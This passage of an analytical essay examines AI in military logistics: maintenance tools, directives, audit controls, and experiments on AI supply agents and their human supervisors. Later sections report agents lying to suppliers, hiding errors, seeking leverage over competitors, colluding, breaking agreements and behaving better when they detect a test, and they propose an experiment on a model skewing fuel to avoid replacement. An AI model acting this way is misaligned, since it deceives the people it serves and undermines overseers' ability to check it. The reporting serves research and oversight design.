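The army's AI-Assisted Maintenance program (AIAM) is further from any decision about allocation. Soldiers have traditionally checked vehicles against bulky paper manuals. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that AIAM has digitised 200 to 250 of these manuals, so a soldier can describe a fault on a phone or tablet and get the relevant instructions. The soldier can also record the fault for a supervisor, who decides what level of repair it needs. Supply clerks see the combined requests and order parts through the army's existing logistics system. About 4,000 users have given feedback. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) said the aim was to relieve soldiers of a "cognitive and administrative burden".

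The first version of AIAM often made things up. Its developers had given publications to an AI model and asked it questions. They then redesigned it to find passages in the manuals and draw its answers directly from them, which reduced the fabrications. A mechanic can check such an answer against the page it came from. The developers also want AIAM to predict repairs, but predictions are much harder to check because someone usually replaces the part before anyone can tell whether it would have failed.

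### From a sensor reading to a repair order

Mechanics traditionally replace a part after a fixed number of hours or when it breaks. With predictive maintenance, they aim to replace it shortly before it would fail. Sensors record engine temperatures, the loads on an airframe and the weather it has flown through. Software combines these readings with the manufacturer's specifications, old maintenance logs and mechanics' knowledge. A model trained on earlier failures then estimates the chance that a part will fail within, say, the next 50 flying hours. If the chance is above a set threshold, the software recommends a repair. A maintenance planner finds a mechanic and a gap in the flying schedule, opens a work order, and has the part ordered if the squadron has none.

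The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose replacing a pump in advance grounds an aircraft for one day, while an unexpected failure grounds it for ten because the squadron has to wait for a new pump. Early replacement is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 10 per cent.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 of these pumps, of which 20 will fail in the next 50 hours. The model flags 16 of the 20, along with 5 per cent of the 980 healthy ones, so 49 of the 65 flagged pumps are fine. If mechanics replace all 65 and the other four fail unexpectedly, the fleet loses 105 aircraft-days, compared with 200 without the model. But it needs 69 replacement pumps instead of 20, and the healthy pumps that were removed stay in the repair pipeline until the workshop has tested and returned them.

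So predictive maintenance can almost halve the time lost in this example and still make a shortage of parts worse. When pumps are scarce, replacing one early either takes more than a day or uses a pump that another aircraft needs more, so the threshold for replacement should rise. Anyone who can set different thresholds for different squadrons can move parts and mechanics between them. A squadron with a higher threshold would appear to need fewer repairs until its pumps began to fail.

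The US Air Force uses the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) for predictive maintenance of aircraft. C3 AI supplies the software, and in 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on the company's contract to $450 million. PANDA assists maintenance staff, who schedule the work. Evidence of its effect is limited. In December 2022, GAO found that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, although Pentagon policy had called for it for well over a decade, and that they hadn't consistently measured its results.

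Wood and colleagues name three ways such systems can fail. The first is *survivorship bias*. A fault that destroys an aircraft often destroys the data too, so the model has fewer examples of it than of harmless faults and underrates it. The statistician Abraham Wald dealt with a similar problem in the Second World War, when only the bombers that came back could be studied. In a supply system, this bias could hurt the units that fight hardest, because they lose the most aircraft and leave the least complete records.

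A model trained on past data may also do badly when an enemy changes how the war is fought, for example by forcing aircraft off their usual bases and onto short, dusty strips. The air force can retrain the model only after it has data from the new conditions, and Wood and colleagues warn that retraining on the necessary scale could itself affect operations.

The third failure is *blindness to strategy*. In a war of attrition, a commander may decide to give some vehicles only the most basic maintenance because he expects to lose them soon. A program built to keep every vehicle in good condition may go on ordering parts for them. The commander could fix this only if the program's designers had anticipated such a war and included a setting for it, like the availability targets in the Air Force's old program for distributing spare parts.

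### China's single network

China has gone further towards putting military supply under one organisation. In 2016 it created the Joint Logistics Support Force, with a headquarters in Wuhan and five regional centres, to support all its armed services. Chinese military writers want "intelligentised" logistics, in which software collects data from vehicles and warehouses, predicts what units will need and sends it before they ask. In 2017 the air force signed agreements with large delivery companies, including SF Express and JD.com, and it has tested supply by drone. Public accounts describe these aims better than the results, and don't establish how often software decides anything without an officer's approval.

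Corruption may give China's leaders another reason to want central records. Gu Junshan, a deputy head of the army's General Logistics Department, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2015. Software that tracked every depot would make theft harder and shift discretion from local quartermasters to whoever ran the software.

The Strategist's article on China's programme pointed out that such a network is vulnerable to jamming and hacking. American systems are vulnerable too. Roberts told the February forum that enemies could attack network connections to disable AI tools, and a 2025 article by DLA lists outages, delays and unauthorised access among the risks of processing data in the cloud. Fragility also depends on design, since a depot with a recent copy of the plan can keep loading trucks for some days after losing contact.

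This fragility gives armies a reason to keep their manual methods, which makes lasting leverage less likely. But in a war with heavy jamming, missing deliveries would surprise nobody, so a skew would be easier to hide.

### Ukraine's points for drones

Ukraine's best-known military software, Delta, is mainly a tool for fighting. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it started in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and civilians. Ukraine also allocates some supplies by formula. Drone units upload video of their hits, officials check it, and the units earn points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1.

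The formula doesn't require AI, but it is the clearest current example of an allocator changing what units do. The government sets how many points each kind of target is worth, and it has raised the values of targets it wants crews to attack more often. Crews know the point values and can work out how to earn more. This supports a mild version of the premise that control over supplies becomes influence (premise 5), because people will change their plans for an allocator that makes an open offer and delivers what it promised. However, the influence belongs to the officials who set the point values, and they could have given orders instead. The scheme also supplements ordinary supply, so a unit in a quiet sector or one whose work is hard to film gets fewer extras but still receives its ordinary supplies.

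### What the weapons directive covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the latest update the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March was from January 2023. The directive sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

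Most weapons of this kind need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before development and again before the forces receive them. The officials must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that realistic tests have shown the weapon works, and that people can shut it down. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or missions can require another review. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

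Commanders and operators who use such weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

The directive applies to all Department of Defense organisations, including the Defense Logistics Agency. But it covers only weapons, so it excludes the agency's logistics software and unarmed vehicles, even fully autonomous ones. The directive would therefore not require approval for a program that released fuel from the war reserve without human authorisation, or for the driverless truck that carried the fuel.

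On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon. The memorandum asked for an update on autonomy in weapon systems, so it did not instruct the Pentagon to add logistics.

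CSIS proposes a wider definition, which would include software that selects targets and commands the weapons that strike them. At one point it also suggests covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which, taken literally, would include a program whose fuel allocation left a battalion stranded in front of an enemy attack. But the definition CSIS recommends still depends on selecting and engaging targets, which a fuel program does not do. A comparable rule for logistics would need a different test, such as whether a program can divert supplies from a unit in combat without a person's consent.

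### Rules that do reach logistics software

Several broader rules cover logistics AI, but unlike the weapons directive, none requires senior officials to approve it in advance. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to both combat and non-combat uses. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 also requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. These are sound standards for a supply program, but they don't specify who checks that a program meets them, or when.

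According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum also requires any outside body, "commercial or otherwise", to get prior approval before it disables, degrades or modifies an AI system that American forces depend on. This rule addresses the threat a logistics vendor could most easily make, but it does less to stop a vendor from raising its price or letting its product become outdated, as manufacturers have been able to do with spare parts and repair data.

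The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). This threat is credible only if the military can manage without the company. The memorandum seems to allow for cases where it can't, since officials can grant waivers of up to a year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A year would be short for replacing a system that supply depended on. The Pentagon had still not finished replacing the F-35's logistics software three years after announcing the change.

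Which rules apply to a program can depend on whether it is a *national security system*. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep a person overseeing it. The memorandum exempts national security systems, which include those used to command forces. But the legal definition of these systems excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll and logistics. The memorandum's rules therefore probably cover an ordinary warehouse program but not one that directs fuel to brigades in a war. NSPM-11 called for a separate policy for national security systems within 90 days, consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate.

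Even under the budget office's rules, a program gets the extra scrutiny only if its output is the principal basis for decisions with serious effects, for example on health and safety or on strategic resources. An agency could reasonably decide that a program ranking fuel requests only assists the officer who signs them. If the officer later signs everything, the program is effectively making the decisions, but the agency's records still describe it as assisting.

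The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has the widest scope, covering military AI from weapons to decision support and payroll. The United States launched it, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should learn to recognise the tendency to trust a machine too much, and that states should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A program allocating ammunition in wartime would surely count as high-consequence. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and each state judges for itself what it covers.

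The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same planning software to supermarkets and armies must still follow the Act for its civilian customers. The exclusion probably makes little difference to military logistics, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and running power networks, and ordinary stock planning isn't among them.

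### Audits, budgets and lawsuits

Logistics AI gets less supervision than weapons at the approval stage. Unlike a supply program, a weapon that picks its own targets usually needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. But supply officers already work under many ordinary controls, because armies have long lost money and goods to theft.

Spending is the most tightly controlled part of military logistics. Only a contracting officer with a written warrant can normally commit the US government to a purchase, and officials who knowingly spend more than Congress has provided commit a crime. Automated orders have to stay within limits that such officials set. Companies that lose a contract also have both a reason and a right to challenge the decision in court. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes a company that sued over a $450 million award,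 alleging that the army had used AI inappropriately in making it. By contrast, a squadron commander who thinks a program has put him too far down the repair queue can complain to his superiors but can't sue.

*Separation of duties* means that different people should authorise a transaction, record it and look after the goods. Like dividing logistics among several organisations, this protects less if everyone relies on the same program for their figures, since all three people may then be signing on the basis of a single source of information. The remedy is to have at least one of them physically count the goods.

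Auditors do count inventory, but the Pentagon failed each of its first eight department-wide financial audits, for fiscal 2018 to 2025. Problems with records of inventory and property, including those for the F-35's shared pool of parts, were among the main reasons. If auditors can't establish how many parts there are, they will struggle to show that one squadron has received less than its share.

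Physical equipment must also meet safety rules, which can restrict automation more than any AI policy. The 8th Theater Sustainment Command eventually wants 30 to 100 medium-sized autonomous vessels in the Pacific. US maritime law requires a minimum crew, which limits uncrewed commercial vessels to tests and pilot programmes. Gardner wants the Coast Guard's rules changed so that uncrewed boats can enter ports. There is no comparable obstacle for the software that decides what the boats carry.

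New software must also pass a security review before it can run on military networks. In September 2026 the Pentagon added procedures for programmers who use AI to write software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Even a secure, well-written program can make logistics mistakes, such as sending fuel to the wrong brigade.

Most of these controls protect money, property and safety. They are weakest over decisions about who gets scarce items first, which matter most for leverage. If allocation software gives one squadron 14 spare parts and another six, the split costs nothing extra and all 20 parts remain on the books, so a financial auditor would have no reason to object. Commanders and their staffs supervise these decisions, but they do it well only if they have the time and the figures to question what the software proposes.

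A program can also be given more authority without triggering any of these controls. A program that recommends truck schedules might at first need an officer's approval for each one, and later send the trucks unless the officer objects. That change might take only a new setting, whereas letting a weapon engage targets without the operator's approval of each one would normally require a new senior review.

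## Tests of AI agents that manage supplies and of the people who supervise them

The risk of letting a logistics program act unless an officer objects depends on what the program would do and whether the officer would object. Researchers have tested AI agents mostly in simulated businesses and studied supervisors mostly in shops, offices and laboratories, so the evidence applies only indirectly to military logistics.

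### The beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player orders from the next one up the chain. Deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Holding stock costs money, and failing to meet an order usually costs more. Human teams reliably produce the *bullwhip effect*, in which a small change in demand causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. One reason is that players lose track of goods they have ordered but not yet received, and order them again.

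In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared them with more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech cohorts. A small model, Qwen-3 4B, ran the chain at 77 per cent lower cost than the students, and at up to 80 per cent lower cost with a budget limit and better information.

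Costs varied widely between runs, even with the same customer demand and instructions. Over 30 runs, Qwen's total cost averaged 1,585 but reached 2,847 in the worst run, while GPT-5 mini's averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order didn't make the results more stable, so the cause was probably a poor ordering policy rather than occasional mistakes. Training Qwen on simulated supply chains cut its average cost to 952 and its worst to 1,353.

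Those models date from 2025. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four newer ones in a version of the game that is closer to a military problem, because the agents had to prepare for a disruption that might never come. The supply chain imports its goods through a port, and on day 11 all four companies are warned that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing it for three days. On day 15 the chance rises to 70 per cent or falls to 30, and on day 16 the port announces whether it will close.

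The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a three-day closure, so if the probability of a closure is 50 per cent, the expected loss is six units. The researchers' benchmark is a simple rule that raises the importer's target stock by the expected loss and leaves the other companies' targets unchanged.

| Who orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered when the risk rose to 70% | Effect of the warnings on expected cost |
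|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 593 | 14.0 | 2 lower |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | 17 higher |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | 26 higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | 62 higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | 169 higher |

Three of the four models over-ordered, and on average the warnings made every model's supply chain more expensive, even when the port did close. The test used only ten sequences of customer demand, so the cost increases for Terra and Sol could be chance, but those for Opus and Sonnet appeared in all ten. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one.

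Part of the damage in the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains came from extra orders by the retailer and wholesaler, which the port didn't supply directly. When Joo and colleagues made every company in the rule-based chain stock up, the companies at the end of the chain drained the importer's stock before the port closed, and the warnings raised the chain's expected cost by 63 instead of 1. An army could make the same mistake if each forward unit's software stocked up before an expected attack and together they emptied the depot meant to supply all the units.

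*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested whether agents obey the rules when supplies fail. Three small current models ran a four-company supply chain, and in some games a fire hit the supplier's plant. The rules barred them from ordering more than a truck could carry, more than they could pay for or more than the supplier could produce. The software blocked only nine of their 864 decisions, nearly all for lack of cash. A keyword search of the agents' public messages found no offer of a secret payment. This is decent evidence against routine rule-breaking, though the agents knew that someone was recording violations. Two older models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time in the experiments by Long and colleagues.

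Amar also reran some games with identical demand. In one, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. An auditor who suspects a logistics agent of favouring one corps might rerun it on the same data to see whether it makes the same choice. With agents this erratic, a different choice would prove nothing, and the variation could mask a real bias. But an agent whose orders vary this much would also struggle to steer a commander for months. The kind of training that stabilised Qwen would make an agent easier to audit, but also more capable of pursuing an aim consistently if it had one.

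The beer game leaves out allocation. Each company has only one customer, so no agent ever decides who goes short.

### Agents that favour some recipients

The best recent evidence on favouritism comes from medicine. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich than for poorer patients with the same symptoms. Nobody had asked for this, and the models had nothing to gain from it. A model that ranked requests for parts could similarly favour a famous regiment, or units whose officers write the best English. That would be unfair but would give the model no leverage, since the units wouldn't know it had favoured them.

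Agents that request supplies can also hoard them. Joo and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which language models bought drugs in a simulated market. Early alerts about possible shortages more than doubled the buyers' stockpiling, while the total supply hardly changed. The American armies in France similarly requested more supplies than they needed in 1944.

### Running a shop

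In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model ordered stock, set prices and tried to avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic reported that the model lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost.

For the second phase, the companies used newer models and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise the shopkeeper. The shop became profitable, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic found that Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. A ministry that appoints one AI to check another should therefore first find out whether they share weaknesses.

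Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent gets $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and honest ones may go bankrupt. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

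Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published in September 2026, reports results for three more models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three lied to suppliers. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus, for example, told a new supplier that it had been paying about a fifth less for each item than it really had.

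Two other findings would worry a supply officer more. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok wrote in its notes a policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent an order twice. A depot program that behaved this way would corrupt the stock records that auditors and commanders rely on.

The instructions didn't forbid any of these actions, and they serve a model whose only goal is a high bank balance. In these cases, then, the model was pursuing its assigned target too hard, like the logistics system in Bollinger and colleagues' ministry story, rather than rebelling against its owner.

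### Agents that look for leverage

A few Vending-Bench agents have tried to use supply as leverage over others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so it could dictate his prices. In its reasoning, the model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

Claude Opus 5 went further in a later contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The three models ran simulated vending machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that Opus began wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two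 for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and waited a week to tell Kimi that it had abandoned one of them.

This is the best experimental support so far for premise 5, that whoever can deny supplies can turn that power into influence. It also weakens the objection that an AI system would seek influence over the people it supplies only if it had an aim beyond its assigned task, because influence can help with the task itself. If a ministry judged its logistics system by the share of deliveries that arrive on time, the system could improve its score by giving faster service to units that order early and in round numbers. Commanders would then gradually plan their operations to suit its schedule.

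The experiments show AI agents trying to gain leverage, but not that the leverage lasted. A rival vending operator can always buy its cola from someone else. A simulated shopkeeper also loses little by breaking a promise, whereas an AI allocating military supplies that broke 11 agreements with the same generals would soon be unable to bargain with them.

Agents can also get good results without such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, according to Andon Labs. Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its competitors about thirty times and decided against it each time, although Opus 5 had joined price cartels in all six of its contests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less misconduct and lower earnings than in earlier Claude models. Behaviour differs so much between versions that a ministry would have to retest after every update.

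Models can also recognise a test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. It remembered the paper describing the benchmark, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and placed such small orders that it missed the wholesale discounts. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a separate experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. The same model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task measured its behaviour. For the previous version, the same change reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and the result is tentative, but if it holds up, a clean record in a recognisable test gives a ministry little evidence of what the model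 will do with real fuel.

### What 698 incidents can tell a ministry

Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem, because nobody is testing the model. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 for conversations in which an AI system appeared to scheme against its user. It counted 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts. In these incidents, systems lied to users, ignored instructions, got round safeguards or pursued goals that nobody had given them. The monthly number of incidents grew almost fivefold over the period.

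According to Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), a summary of the research, the researchers first collected posts that mentioned an AI model along with some sign of bad behaviour and included a screenshot or a link to the conversation. A language model screened the posts, more detailed scoring followed, and the researchers then removed duplicates. By the same account, the 183,000 transcripts were what remained of 3.39 million posts.

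That is about one incident for every 260 transcripts, or one for every 4,900 posts. Neither figure measures how often AI systems misbehave, because people post conversations when something odd has happened, which makes incidents far too common in the sample, while many other incidents go unnoticed or are never posted. The number of incidents may have grown partly because more people use AI or are interested in catching it misbehaving. Incidents in military logistics would be missing from the count even if they were common, because soldiers aren't supposed to post screenshots of software such as a fuel allocation program on X.

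*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is smaller but more informative about concealment. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. This suggests that a ministry that keeps full logs and has someone read them could still catch today's agents, but the evidence is limited because an agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to appear on the list.

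### Staff who overrule the software

Bollinger and colleagues expect people to check an AI system less and less as it proves useful, but shop staff have not done this with automatic ordering, which shops have used for decades.

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets. Managers regularly changed the software's suggested orders, mostly by moving them from busy days to quiet ones. This was reasonable, because staff have to unpack the deliveries and the software didn't account for how busy they were.

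Other overrides do harm. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, whose work is somewhat like supplying spares to a motor pool, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that letting merchants override the software's stocking decisions reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average, though overrides helped for products whose sales were still growing. Fildes and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with later sales. Planners' large corrections tended to improve the forecasts, but small ones often made them worse, and upward corrections were much more likely to be wrong than downward ones.

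People may also give up on logistics software too soon, because an army at war would see it make many mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in a series of experiments that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than they had.

All this suggests that a program could not easily take control of the supply system. Officers who routinely change its allocations, even for bad reasons, make it harder for the program to direct supplies precisely. But a staff officer dividing fuel between two corps may have only the program's figures, whereas a store manager can see his own shelves. A squadron commander knows how many of his aircraft are grounded but not whether another squadron got the parts he was waiting for.

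If an army found that its officers' overrides of a supply program grounded more aircraft, it could reasonably restrict them, and the program would gain discretion because it was better at its job. Overrides by US Air Force officials in the early 1990s mostly helped, but those officials were correcting priority codes much cruder than a current forecasting model.

### Whether people trust a machine too much

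Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. The experiments closest to war have mostly used civilians.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed people a quick series of aerial images and asked them to decide whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). The effect is large, but the images were hard to remember, and people who are unsure can sensibly take advice from an adviser they assume knows something. The participants were students and members of the public with no responsibility for a real strike.

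In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew more. Many officers may soon be in the middle group, experienced enough with AI to rely on it but unable to tell when it fails.

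Professionals look more cautious about following algorithms. Selten and colleagues (2023) tested a mock predictive-policing system on 124 Dutch police officers, who followed its recommendations mainly when they matched the officers' own judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The last experiment came shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm and wrongly pursued parents for benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary.

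The comparison with human experts also measures only whether people defer more to software than to those experts. An officer who signs everything he receives from both his human deputy and the software would show no automation bias by this measure, even though the software would be making his decisions.

The police result suggests that a skewed recommendation could pass most easily when it matches what the supervisor already believes. A supply officer who thinks the southern corps wastes fuel would probably accept a recommendation to send it less, but object if the program cut the northern corps by the same amount. None of these experiments covers weeks of repeated supply decisions, so they can't show whether the officer's attention would fade.

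### The missing experiment

No public test appears to give an AI system both authority over scarce supplies in a war and a reason to misuse that authority, though armed forces may have run one in secret. The typhoon experiment involves scarce supplies but no conflict of interest. Vending-Bench gives the model a motive for misuse but doesn't involve a military. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models lead simulated countries and choose between actions such as negotiating and attacking, but the models didn't divide fuel between their own forces.

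A test of an AI agent that manages supplies wouldn't be hard to build. Two simulated corps could share a fuel supply that covers 80 per cent of their needs for 60 days. Their commander would instruct the model in writing to treat them equally unless he orders otherwise. The model would divide the fuel each day and explain its decision to him. In half the runs, it would also learn that the southern corps' commander wants to replace it with a competitor's program. Everything else would stay the same, so a lower share for the southern corps in those runs would come from the model's motive to avoid replacement rather than from incompetence. The researchers would compare the explanations it gives the commander with its actual reasons, as far as its written reasoning reveals them.

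Because agents are erratic, the test would need many runs. If the southern share varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, researchers would need about 44 runs in each half of the test for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a skew of three points. Andon Labs puts the cost of a Vending-Bench run at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, all 88 runs would cost about $9,000 to $71,000, depending on the model.

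A second experiment would test the people and wouldn't need a misbehaving model. Real supply officers would run the two corps while an ordinary program undersupplied one of them by 5, 10 or 20 per cent. Some teams would have independent stock counts, and others only the program's figures. The researchers would record how many days the officers took to notice, whether they blamed the program, and how long they needed to allocate the fuel by hand. Comparing the time needed for manual allocation with the corps' days of supply would test premise 4, that taking the authority back is slow or costly, much more directly than the experience of a shipping company or a grocery distributor can.

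A test of Premise 5 would need both a model with a motive and officers who could change their plans in response to it. If the southern commander dropped his proposal to replace the program and his fuel supply then improved, the model would have had leverage over him, whether or not he knew it. Researchers would have to repeat the test with a program that restored the fuel at random, since commanders drop proposals for many reasons.

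An army could mix real requests from a past exercise into the model's routine work and compare its recommendations with what the staff did. Using real requests in this way would reduce the chance that the model recognises the test. The army would not move any fuel based on the model's advice on these requests, so it could run the test for months without risk to any unit.
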